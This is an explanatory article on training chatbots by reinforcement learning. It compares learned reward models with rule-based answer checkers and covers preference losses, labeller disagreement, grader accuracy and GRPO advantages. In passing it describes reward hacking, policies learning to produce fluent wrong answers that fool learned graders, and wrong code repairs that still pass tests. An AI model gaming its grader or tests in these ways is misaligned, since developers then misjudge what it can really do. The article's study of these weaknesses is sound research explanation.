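# Training chatbots with a learned grader or with checks against known answers

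## What are the two kinds of grader?

Reinforcement learning is the part of a chatbot's training in which it learns from scores. The chatbot writes several responses to a request, a grader gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers rely mainly on two kinds of grader. A reward model is a neural network that scores a response without access to a correct answer. Developers usually fit it to comparisons in which people chose the better of two responses, and training a chatbot with a reward model fitted this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An answer checker is an ordinary program that rewards a response if its result matches a known answer or passes fixed tests. Training with an answer checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

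### The training loop

Grading comes late in the making of a chatbot, after pretraining. In pretraining, a network processes a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). This produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chatbot built on the same base model, gave the name and Bush's dates in office, then stopped.

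*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes such failures to the training objective, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning closes much of the gap. Developers gather requests paired with good responses and train the model to predict those responses, using the same next-token objective as before. This teaches the model the form of an answer. But it trains the model to imitate one given response token by token, without any information about which of two whole responses is better or which responses to avoid.

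Reinforcement learning adds that information. Researchers here treat the chatbot as a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability, π(y | x). One pass through the loop has four steps:

1. The training system draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, which differ because generation involves chance.
3. A grader turns each pair of prompt and response into a single number, the reward r(x, y).
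4. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-reward responses become more probable and low-reward responses less so.

The loop then starts again with the altered policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental run by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which each step used 32 questions with 16 responses apiece. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so about 5.3 million responses needed a score in roughly 198 hours. Human markers could not keep that pace, so the grader has to be automatic, whether it imitates human markers or does without them.

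*Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a later chapter of Lambert's textbook, explains that the rest of the training loop stays much the same whichever grader supplies the score. The choice of grader changes which requests a developer can usefully use in the loop.

### Four requests

In Lambert's example, the policy has to add up all the prime numbers below 20. It writes out its working and puts its final answer in a box. A short search pattern extracts the answer, and the checker compares it with 77, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Because only the final number counts, a response earns full marks even if it contains two errors that cancel out, or if its working is correct but no pupil could follow it. The quality of the explanation remains a matter of judgement.

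Code can pass its tests and still be poor. Lambert's second example asks for a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The checker runs the function on 0, 1 and 10 and compares the outputs with the right values. His sample solution passes, but it calls itself twice at every step, so its running time grows exponentially and it would never finish in practice for n = 100. A fourth test with a large input and a time limit would catch this, and DeepSeek generated tests of that sort for its competition problems. Tests can therefore check speed as well as correctness if someone thinks to write them, but it is much harder to test whether a colleague could read and maintain the code.

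Suppose a user asks for a condolence letter of under 150 words to a colleague whose father has died. A program can count the words, look for the colleague's name and confirm that the letter is in English. It can do all of this without error, but it can't tell whether the letter would comfort anyone. Comparing the letter with a stored example letter wouldn't help either, because two good letters may not share a sentence. Judging tact and warmth in training takes a person, or a network that predicts what a person would prefer.

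A medical question can suit either kind of grader, depending on how the developer poses it. "Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy?", with four options, is as easy to check as the sum, because the program only compares one letter with another. DeepSeek-R1's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions of this type, 7.3 per cent of them on subjects such as health and medicine. But a user is more likely to write that a headache has lasted three days and ask whether to see a doctor, and then there is no letter to match. A checker could in principle compare the reply's plainly true or false statements, such as a maximum dose, with a reference. But it takes judgement, preferably a doctor's, to decide whether the reply asks about the right warning signs and alarms the user neither too much nor too little. This is harder than grading the condolence letter, because a kind and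 fluent reply can also be wrong, and a grader without the answer may not detect the error.

### Where the boundary runs

It is easy to treat "learned" as if it meant "without a correct answer", and "programmed" as if it meant "with one". These are separate distinctions. One concerns how the grader works, by written rules or by a trained network. The other concerns what the grader has to go on, which may be the prompt and response alone or may include a correct answer. All four combinations exist, and Guo and colleagues used every one of them in making DeepSeek-R1:

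| | Correct answer supplied | No correct answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| **Programmed** | Compares the final answer to a maths problem with the stored one | Measures the share of words in the intended language |
| **Learned** | A language model marks a response against a reference answer | A reward model scores helpfulness |

The lower left cell does not fit a simple division between learned graders and checks against known answers, because its grader is a neural network that is given the reference answer. DeepSeek used this kind of grader for some reasoning questions where it could not rely on rules to compare answers. It gave an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, the question, the reference answer and the response, and had it judge whether the response was correct. (DeepSeek used these verdicts to select examples for supervised fine-tuning, not as rewards.) Such a reference-guided grader can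 misread a response, just as a reward model can, but it does not have to solve the problem itself. The upper right cell holds the reverse case, a rule that exactly measures a property unrelated to whether the response is right.

A developer can read a rule and find its faults, but a network's faults are spread across billions of parameters and usually show up only in its scores. A grader that is given the correct answer needs to know less. When a prompt has no single correct answer, a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for that prompt, gives a learned grader some of the same help.

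Programs graded by tests fit the table less neatly. The tests contain correct outputs for a few inputs but no correct program, and many different programs can pass them. Lambert recalls that his team first planned to call RLVR reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards, but chose "verifiable" because a function can confirm that a solution is correct even if nobody has stored that solution.

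The boundary also doesn't follow subject lines. Even in mathematics, some tasks are hard to grade with an answer checker. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training set because their correctness is hard to determine automatically, and kept only problems that end in a number, an expression or an equation. But a program can verify proofs written in a formal language, and Lambert lists earlier work that trained models on that signal. So a developer can sometimes move a task across the boundary by changing the form of the response, although the model then trains on a somewhat different task.

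### Three recipes

RLHF reached chatbots before RLVR did, and the kind of requests people were making goes some way to explain it. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to turn the base model GPT-3 into something that followed instructions. When they sorted the prompts that customers had sent, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent, while classification and question answering, the tasks that automatic measures handle well, made up about 18 per cent. A checker would have had little to do. Their recipe for the resulting models, InstructGPT, became the standard one:

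- About 40 contractors wrote model responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations.
- Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their preferences.
- OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts that carried no human labels at all, with the reward model standing in for the contractors.

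The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that the training method gave these contractors more of what they liked, but weaker evidence that it would do so for anyone else. Ouyang and colleagues described the target as the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

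*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024) kept the reinforcement learning objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verification function. It also gave the method its name, although researchers had been training models on the correctness of their answers since at least 2022, mostly to raise only mathematics or coding scores. Tülu 3 made the method one stage in the training of a general chatbot. The developers began with supervised fine-tuning on about 939,000 prompts, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses and needs no separate reward model to score new ones. They chose DPO partly because it required less computation. In their comparison, reinforcement learning against a reward model took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one and gave similar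 average results.

RLVR came last and used 29,946 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with stored answers. The other half were instructions with a checkable constraint, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and each constraint had its own small program to verify it. A response earned 10 points if it passed and none otherwise. The constraint prompts belong in the upper right of the table above, so RLVR has included rewards without a stored answer since the term was introduced.

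DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and made reinforcement learning central to training. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning. It reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For DeepSeek-R1, the company alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, including one for keeping to a single language. It then sampled many responses from the improved model and kept the correct ones, which gave it about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks and fine-tuned again on the whole set.

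DeepSeek used both kinds of grader in the last stage of reinforcement learning. Rule-based checks graded answers to mathematics, code, science and logic questions, while two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, graded responses to general requests. DeepSeek had trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses compared by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people, so any human feedback was rather indirect. Only the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps used preference rewards, because longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without getting better at the intended task. For the same reason, DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning questions.

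### Reinforcement learning's share of the computing

DeepSeek-R1 was influential, but it used little compute for reinforcement learning by later standards. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), a December lecture, compares its GPU-hours with those of two models from that autumn. A GPU-hour is one specialised processor running for one hour.

| Model | Pretraining, million GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, million GPU-hours | Ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining |
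|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 (estimate) | about 0.44 | about 4 times (estimate) |

Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that the company Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, on 16 October. Beam's reinforcement learning ran on about 10,500 processors for four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The DeepSeek figure is, if anything, too high, because it includes the experimental R1-Zero run, which used 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 41,000 for DeepSeek-R1 itself.

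The ratios for the newer models should be discounted somewhat. Thinking Machines, the developer of Inkling 2 Small, did not report how many processors it used for pretraining, so Lambert estimated the number. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because much of the time is spent generating responses, which uses the processors less fully. Even so, the ratio to pretraining rose from one-twentieth to more than one, which is too large a change for these problems to explain. Lambert also presents estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that show a similar shift at the largest developers. Between early 2024 and late 2026, post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 55 per cent of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI, while pretraining fell from 67 to 7 per cent.

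None of these totals separates training against checkers from training against learned graders, and crediting all the growth to checkers would be a mistake. In a talk the month before, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) listed language-model graders among the reasons that reinforcement learning at the leading companies uses so much computing, since developers now rely on them heavily for tasks that no program can verify.

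## How does each grader arrive at a score?

### Turning comparisons into numbers

A reward model learns from comparisons of responses to the same prompt. The InstructGPT contractors ranked the responses, and each ranking gave a comparison for every pair, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it fitted the training pairs closely but did worse on new ones. Each response appeared in several pairs, so the model was in effect training on the same few responses repeatedly. Treating all the pairs from a prompt as a single training example prevented the overfitting. It also reduced the computation, because the model had to process each response only once.

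The network was a fine-tuned language model. OpenAI removed its last layer, which converts the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and trained the model to output a single number instead. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter chatbot, partly because training a reward model as large as the chatbot could be unstable.

A comparison records only a winner, and the network has to produce a number. The usual bridge between them is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, call the canonical formulation. It ties the probability that a person prefers response A to response B to the gap between their scores:

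P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by reducing this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

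Suppose the reward model scores one condolence letter 1.5 and another 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that a person will choose the first letter with probability 0.73. If the labeller chooses it, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap. If the labeller chooses the second letter, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap. The strength of the push on the scores equals the probability the model gave to the rejected letter, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The push is therefore nearly three times as strong when the labeller makes the less expected choice.

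If seven of ten people prefer the first letter, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.7, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. The gap therefore reflects how often people prefer the first letter, not how much better they think it is. If all ten preferred it, even slightly, minimizing the loss would keep widening the gap.

Both formulas use only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction and the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5, and a developer could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing either. A score of 3 for a letter and 2 for a piece of code therefore does not show that the letter is better. OpenAI shifted all the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0, but it used the same shift for every prompt, so this did not make scores comparable between prompts.

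### How far people agree

Using a single scale also assumes that people's preferences are consistent enough to fit on it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces this assumption to a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, under which a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey a few axioms. It argues that essentially none of the axioms hold for the people who label chatbot responses. Their preferences change as they work and depend on how the question is asked, and with complex responses they can be circular. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce their choices.

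Labellers also disagree with one another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, reported that two labellers chose the same summary 72 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The researchers agreed among themselves no more often, at about 73 per cent, so carelessness explains only part of the disagreement. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Discarding the less reliable labels generally made the reward model less accurate.

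InstructGPT covered a much wider range of requests, yet the figures were similar. Its training labellers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of the unseen group with 69.6 per cent. The small drop suggests that the models had learned something more general than the habits of particular labellers.

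The reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have. A model could do slightly better by predicting the majority's choice, which can match an individual's more often than one random colleague's choice does. If labellers agree 72.6 per cent of the time, a perfect predictor of the majority would be right between 73 and 84 per cent of the time. It would be 73 per cent if the disagreement were confined to pairs that divide people equally, and 84 per cent if it were spread evenly over all pairs.

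More recent data suggest real disagreement about many prompts. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed datasets in which several people judged the same material. In one, MultiPref, each response was preferred by at least one person in 45.6 per cent of pairs. In another, where people rated responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, 24.3 per cent of responses received both low and high ratings. People agreed far more about harm, with fully consistent judgements on 87.1 per cent of the MultiPref examples.

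A Bradley–Terry score can't show this division. If five people prefer one letter and five the other, the best-fitting gap between the letters' scores is zero, the same as for two letters that nobody can tell apart. Wang and colleagues replaced the single score with a network that generates many possible scores for the same response. These scores fell into separate clusters for 63.2 per cent of the responses on which people were polarised, but also for 37.6 per cent of those on which people nearly agreed, so clustering is at best a rough sign of disagreement. The spread of scores still helped to identify doubtful verdicts. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons rose from 80.8 per cent to 88.1 per cent when the least certain 30 per cent were left out.

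### Comparisons and verdicts written by AI

Language models now do much of the comparing that people used to do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early version from 2022, in which researchers gave a language model a set of written rules and had it generate the feedback. The introduction to Part 3 of Lambert's textbook (Manning edition) says that AI-generated data is increasingly replacing human annotation. The reward model is still trained with the same loss, but it now learns to predict another model's choices, including any consistent mistakes.

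A language model can also do the grading itself. A conventional reward model outputs a number without any explanation, while a generative reward model writes an assessment first. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that compares two responses to a prompt in three steps. It lists the criteria that matter for the request, decides for each criterion which response is better or whether they tie, and then names an overall winner. Other graders of this type rate a single response on a fixed scale. Malik and colleagues tried both formats with each language model and kept whichever worked better for that model.

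Developers often train generative reward models by reinforcement learning, with a stored preference label as the known answer, so in effect an answer checker trains the reward model. It checks only the final choice, not the verdicts on individual criteria that the model gives as its reasons. Chen and colleagues found that training on the final choice alone raised the share of correct choices from 72.8 to 74.9 per cent but lowered the share of correct verdicts from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. This fits the suspicion that the model settled on a winner from surface cues and wrote verdicts to match.

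To fix this, they trained a second network to judge one criterion at a time without access to the overall choice, and rewarded the generative model when its verdicts agreed with that network's. They also used reference criteria to guide what the model wrote. Together these changes brought correct choices to 76.7 per cent and correct verdicts to 65.8 per cent. The verdict figure is approximate because verdicts were checked against human comments that another language model had sorted into criteria, but about a third of the verdicts the model gave as reasons were still wrong. Developers can't assume that a generative grader's explanation caused its score.

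Writing criteria first can make a grader's choices worse. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to select the best of several responses, and it was right 57.0 per cent of the time. When it first wrote a rubric for the prompt and used that to choose, accuracy fell to 50.6 per cent. The model wrote the rubric without seeing the responses, so it often left out what distinguished them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model, barely improved with its own rubrics, from 68.3 to 68.7 per cent.

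Guidance prepared in advance did help. Yue and colleagues used 100 solved cases from each subject area to write and select a short guide to judging in that area, which set out what order to work in and what to prioritise. With these guides, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 86.8 per cent. Some of the gain probably comes from learning the test's conventions, because the solved cases came from the same benchmark as the questions. For example, the model's score on safety prompts rose from 68.0 to 96.4 per cent. Since the model is capable, its lower score without the guide is more likely to have come from judging differently from the benchmark's makers what should be refused than from being unable to recognise a refusal.

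### How accurate learned graders are now

Those percentages come from RewardBench 2, a test Malik and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them real requests that people had made to chatbots. In five of its six areas, the grader has to give the highest score to the one good response among four, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The sixth area, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good grader scores every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

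The best reward model at publication, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 per cent. It scored 98.4 per cent on spotting off-topic responses and 96.7 per cent on safety, but only 77.6 per cent on mathematics and 66.3 per cent on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A program can check such an instruction without error, and Malik and colleagues used programs to label these examples. Yue and colleagues left out Ties, and without it the same reward model averages 84.7 per cent. This 2025 model, with 8 billion parameters, is therefore about two points behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its guides, although the two were not tested on exactly the same questions.

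Progress has been clearer on RM-Bench, which tests whether a grader can identify the better response regardless of presentation. In its hard setting, the wrong response is the more elaborately written or formatted one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for many published reward models. An older one, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, was right on 88.9 per cent of the easy pairs but only 42.1 per cent of the hard ones, which is below chance. The best of the newer Skywork models, which output only a number, scored 97.6 and 93.5 per cent. The generative model that Chen and colleagues built averaged 75.7 per cent on RM-Bench, the highest in their comparison, but they did not include the newer Skywork series. These results give little sign that a grader has to write out its reasons to be accurate on this test.

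Predicting what people prefer has proved harder than separating right responses from wrong ones. In a table that Wang and colleagues compiled in September 2026, the strongest reward model scored 82.6 per cent on RM-Bench but only 70.6 per cent on a test scored against human preferences. No other model in the table reached 70 per cent on the preference test. The top score is close to the rate at which OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another, though the comparison is loose because the datasets differ. If people disagree that often, a better network can't raise the preference score much.

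Narrower questions produce more agreement, at least among AI graders. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mark responses to health questions against 454 written criteria. Each pair agreed on 84.4 to 90.8 per cent of the criteria, and all three agreed on 81.5 per cent. They may have been right less often than they agreed, because models can share a mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic graders, cites a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

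### Matching an answer with the key

An answer checker has to determine whether two pieces of text mean the same thing, though it involves no training or preferences. For example, the stored answer to a probability question might be "1/2" while a response ends with "0.5" in a box. A checker handles this case in three steps.

1. It extracts the final answer, usually by searching for the box. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) recommends taking the answer that appears after the reasoning, since a long chain of working may contain several answers that the model went on to discard.
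2. It normalises both answers by removing differences that carry no meaning, such as spaces, currency signs or a closing full stop. Here nothing changes, and the two strings are still "1/2" and "0.5".
3. It tests whether they are equivalent. A checker that compares the strings character by character finds a mismatch and gives a reward of 0. A better one converts both to numbers and compares them within a small tolerance, or passes them to an algebra program, which subtracts one from the other and finds that nothing is left.

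Each step can fail. Gupta and Joshi report that changes in extraction alone can move a model's score on a standard mathematics test by up to 10 points. The Skywork developers warn that parsing the stored answer can alter the expression, and that Math-Verify, a widely used checker, can make mistakes on unusual formats or on problems with several answers. Loose matching can instead accept wrong answers. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger.

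A checker's settings matter as much as the software. In one audit, a researcher rewrote stored answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran four configurations of common checkers on them. The most lenient accepted 95.2 per cent of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8 per cent. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the rewrites. Most of the failures did not involve difficult mathematics; for one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle.

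Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often such errors occur on real responses. They sampled solutions to problems from four mathematics collections and had GPT-4o decide whether each final answer agreed with the stored one. Two people checked 1,000 of its decisions and almost always agreed. The researchers then ran three popular checkers on the solutions of one strong reasoning model. All three had a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at least 99 per cent of the answers they accepted were right. Their recall, the share of right answers that they accepted, was lower:

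| Checker | Recall, average of four mathematics sets | Recall, hardest mathematics set | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The rejected answers include 45° where the key has π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the key has the symbol for "n choose 4". Answers in physics or finance vary more in form, so recall drops sharply in the last column. Two of the three checkers reject more than half of the right answers to such questions.

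Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong and asked two language models to review them. Both models judged 87,000 of the responses (38.5 per cent) to be right. The researchers reviewed 200 of these judgements by hand and found one mistake. The most common cause of the checker's wrong rejections was ordinary language in one of the two answers being compared, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other.

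The figure sounds far worse than a recall of about 0.9 because it is a share of the rejected responses, whereas recall is a share of the right ones. The abstract of *TinyV* wrongly describes it as a share of all responses. If 800 of 1,000 responses are right, a checker with a recall of 0.86 that never accepts a wrong answer will reject 112 right responses along with the 200 wrong ones, so 36 per cent of its rejections are mistakes. Xu and colleagues sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, so the false rejections amounted to less than 9 per cent of all responses.

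A small language model can recover many of the correct answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Huang and colleagues kept the rule-based checker and passed only the answers it rejected, along with the stored answers, to a small language model. A general model with 1.5 billion parameters raised average recall on the mathematics sets from 0.93 to 0.96, and precision fell only slightly. A model of the same size that its developers had trained for checking raised recall to 0.99. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a language model as the main checker, because its problems have answers that are hard to compare with rules. It found that a strong model mattered most on such problems, and that the choice of checker made little difference where most answers were plain numbers.

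### Running tests and checking proofs

Checking code by running tests avoids the problem of notation, because the computer runs the program whatever its style. But the tests try only a handful of the possible inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite researchers who enlarged the tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, 80-fold. Measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9 per cent, because many programs had passed only when the inputs on which they failed were left out. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3 per cent of the programs that a larger test set rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so stricter tests also reject some correct programs.

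Tests can also accept wrong answers on larger tasks. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair real faults in published software and uses the software's own tests to check the repair. In one audit, an automated attacker was allowed repeated attempts, and on 28.5 per cent of the sampled tasks it found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. A language model was asked to write additional tests to address this, but 61.9 per cent of the tests it wrote rejected the correct repair.

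Formal proof checkers come closest to certainty. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the writer states a theorem and gives a proof in code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. A proof that passes establishes the statement in the file, but that statement may not express the problem someone meant to pose. For example, a theorem about all whole numbers larger than 5 and smaller than 3 is true and easy to prove, but worthless because no such numbers exist. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, including empty statements like this one and statements that are impossible to prove. The auditors confirmed 398 of them by machine.

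The stored answer may also be wrong, in which case even a flawless comparison rejects the right answer and rewards any response that repeats the mistake. Reference solutions were faulty for 11 per cent of HumanEval problems, according to the survey, and annotators had made errors in 62 per cent of a sample of database queries. Xu and colleagues came across only three wrong keys in their mathematics data, but they had asked their reviewers whether a response agreed with the key, which is a poor way to find wrong keys.

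### Which way each grader errs

A reward model that outputs a bare score neither accepts nor rejects anything. Its mistake is to put two responses in the wrong order, which favours one and penalises the other at the same time. Its errors get a direction only when a developer sets a cut-off, and moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other. For graders that give a verdict, Gupta and Joshi collect error rates from several studies:

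| Grader | Material | Wrong items accepted | Right items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model checking answers | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak language model marking rubric criteria | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak language model marking rubric criteria | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward model used to accept or reject (AceMath-7B-RM) | Mathematics, with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

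Rules that compare answers mostly err by rejecting right answers, because a right answer can take many forms and a wrong one seldom matches the key. Language models mostly err by accepting wrong answers. They are better at recognising an unfamiliar form of the right answer, but a fluent wrong response can also fool them, and a policy in training may learn to produce whatever does. There are exceptions, such as AceMath-7B-RM in the last row, a learned grader that rejected nearly two-fifths of the right responses. Programs can err in either direction, since thin test suites accept wrong code and tests written by a language model tend to reject good code. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its family.

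These rates also depend on which model wrote the responses being graded. Huang and colleagues found that the recall of a rule-based checker fell as the model writing the answers became stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match. Graders that work without the reference answer can deteriorate much further. In one study in the survey, a language model grading this way caught 68 per cent of the wrong solutions when a weak model had written them, and 17 per cent when a strong model had.

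## How does a score change the model?

The training algorithm handles a score the same way whichever grader produced it, and whether or not the score is accurate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), writes the updates of six training methods as one formula. It treats the source of the reward, either a rule or a model, as a separate component, so changing the grader changes only the numbers that enter the formula. DeepSeek first ran GRPO with a trained reward model, and later used it with both rule-based and model-based rewards for DeepSeek-R1.

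### The policy gradient

For any response that a policy has just written, calculus gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters so that the response becomes more probable. The policy gradient method moves them in that direction if the response was good, and in the opposite direction if it was bad. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the textbook, builds the whole family of algorithms on one relation:

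change in θ ∝ A(x, y) · ∇θ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and ∇θ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to change them to make response y to prompt x more probable. A(x, y) is the advantage, which is positive for a response that was better than average and negative for one that was worse. Doubling a response's advantage doubles the change it contributes. The training system averages these changes over all the responses in a batch and then adjusts the parameters once.

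The grader affects this formula only through the advantage. The algorithm doesn't need to compute how the score would change if the response were slightly different, so the grader can be a Python script or a neural network.

In the usual version of GRPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a response reaches the right answer but includes unnecessary steps, training reinforces those steps along with the useful ones. Over many samples, steps that don't affect the answer appear about as often in wrong responses as in right ones, so the increases and decreases in their probability mostly cancel out.

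### Comparing responses within a group

Raw rewards would make poor advantages. If a reward model scored every response to an easy request between 5 and 6, each response would get a strong upward push, and the best would get only a slightly stronger one. The algorithm needs a baseline for comparison. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual algorithm for RLHF, trains another network to predict the reward, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO saves this expense by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt and comparing each reward with the group's average:

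advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. *DeepSeekMath* points out that the method suits reward models because they also learn from comparisons of responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt, and subtracting the mean removes it.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a mathematics problem and two are right. A checker's rewards for them have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Suppose a reward model also scores them, but it gives higher scores to clear writing and does not penalize the mistake in one fluent response. Its scores have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.73.

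| Response | Checker's reward | Advantage | Reward model's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, terse | 1 | +1.73 | 0.2 | +0.26 |
| Right, clear | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.36 |
| Wrong, fluent | 0 | −0.58 | 1.4 | +1.90 |
| Five others, all wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −0.5 each | −0.70 each |

The checker gives both right responses the same push, although one is much easier to follow. The reward model makes a useful distinction here, pushing the clear response about five times as hard as the terse one. However, it gives its largest push to the fluent wrong response. One such scoring error does little damage among thousands of groups, but if the reward model consistently overrates fluent wrong responses, the policy will produce more of them.

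These advantages would be the same if the checker scored responses on a different scale. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system built by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses rewards of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. With those rewards, the right and wrong responses here would still get advantages of +1.73 and −0.58.

### When every response gets the same mark

If all eight responses are right, a checker gives each a reward of 1. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight are wrong. Such groups are common. A policy that solves a problem 90 per cent of the time gets all eight right in 43 per cent of groups, and a policy that solves it 5 per cent of the time gets all eight wrong in 66 per cent.

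The DAPO paper reports that the share of prompts with only right responses kept rising during training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch. The system discards groups of responses that are all right or all wrong, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. When the developers added this step as the last of five changes to GRPO, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50 per cent. The gain might have been different without the other four changes.

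A reward model seldom gives two responses exactly the same score, so it still ranks a group of responses that are all right or all wrong. It can give the highest score to the clearest of eight right responses, but if all eight are wrong, the highest score may go to the one nearest to a solution or merely to the most convincing one.

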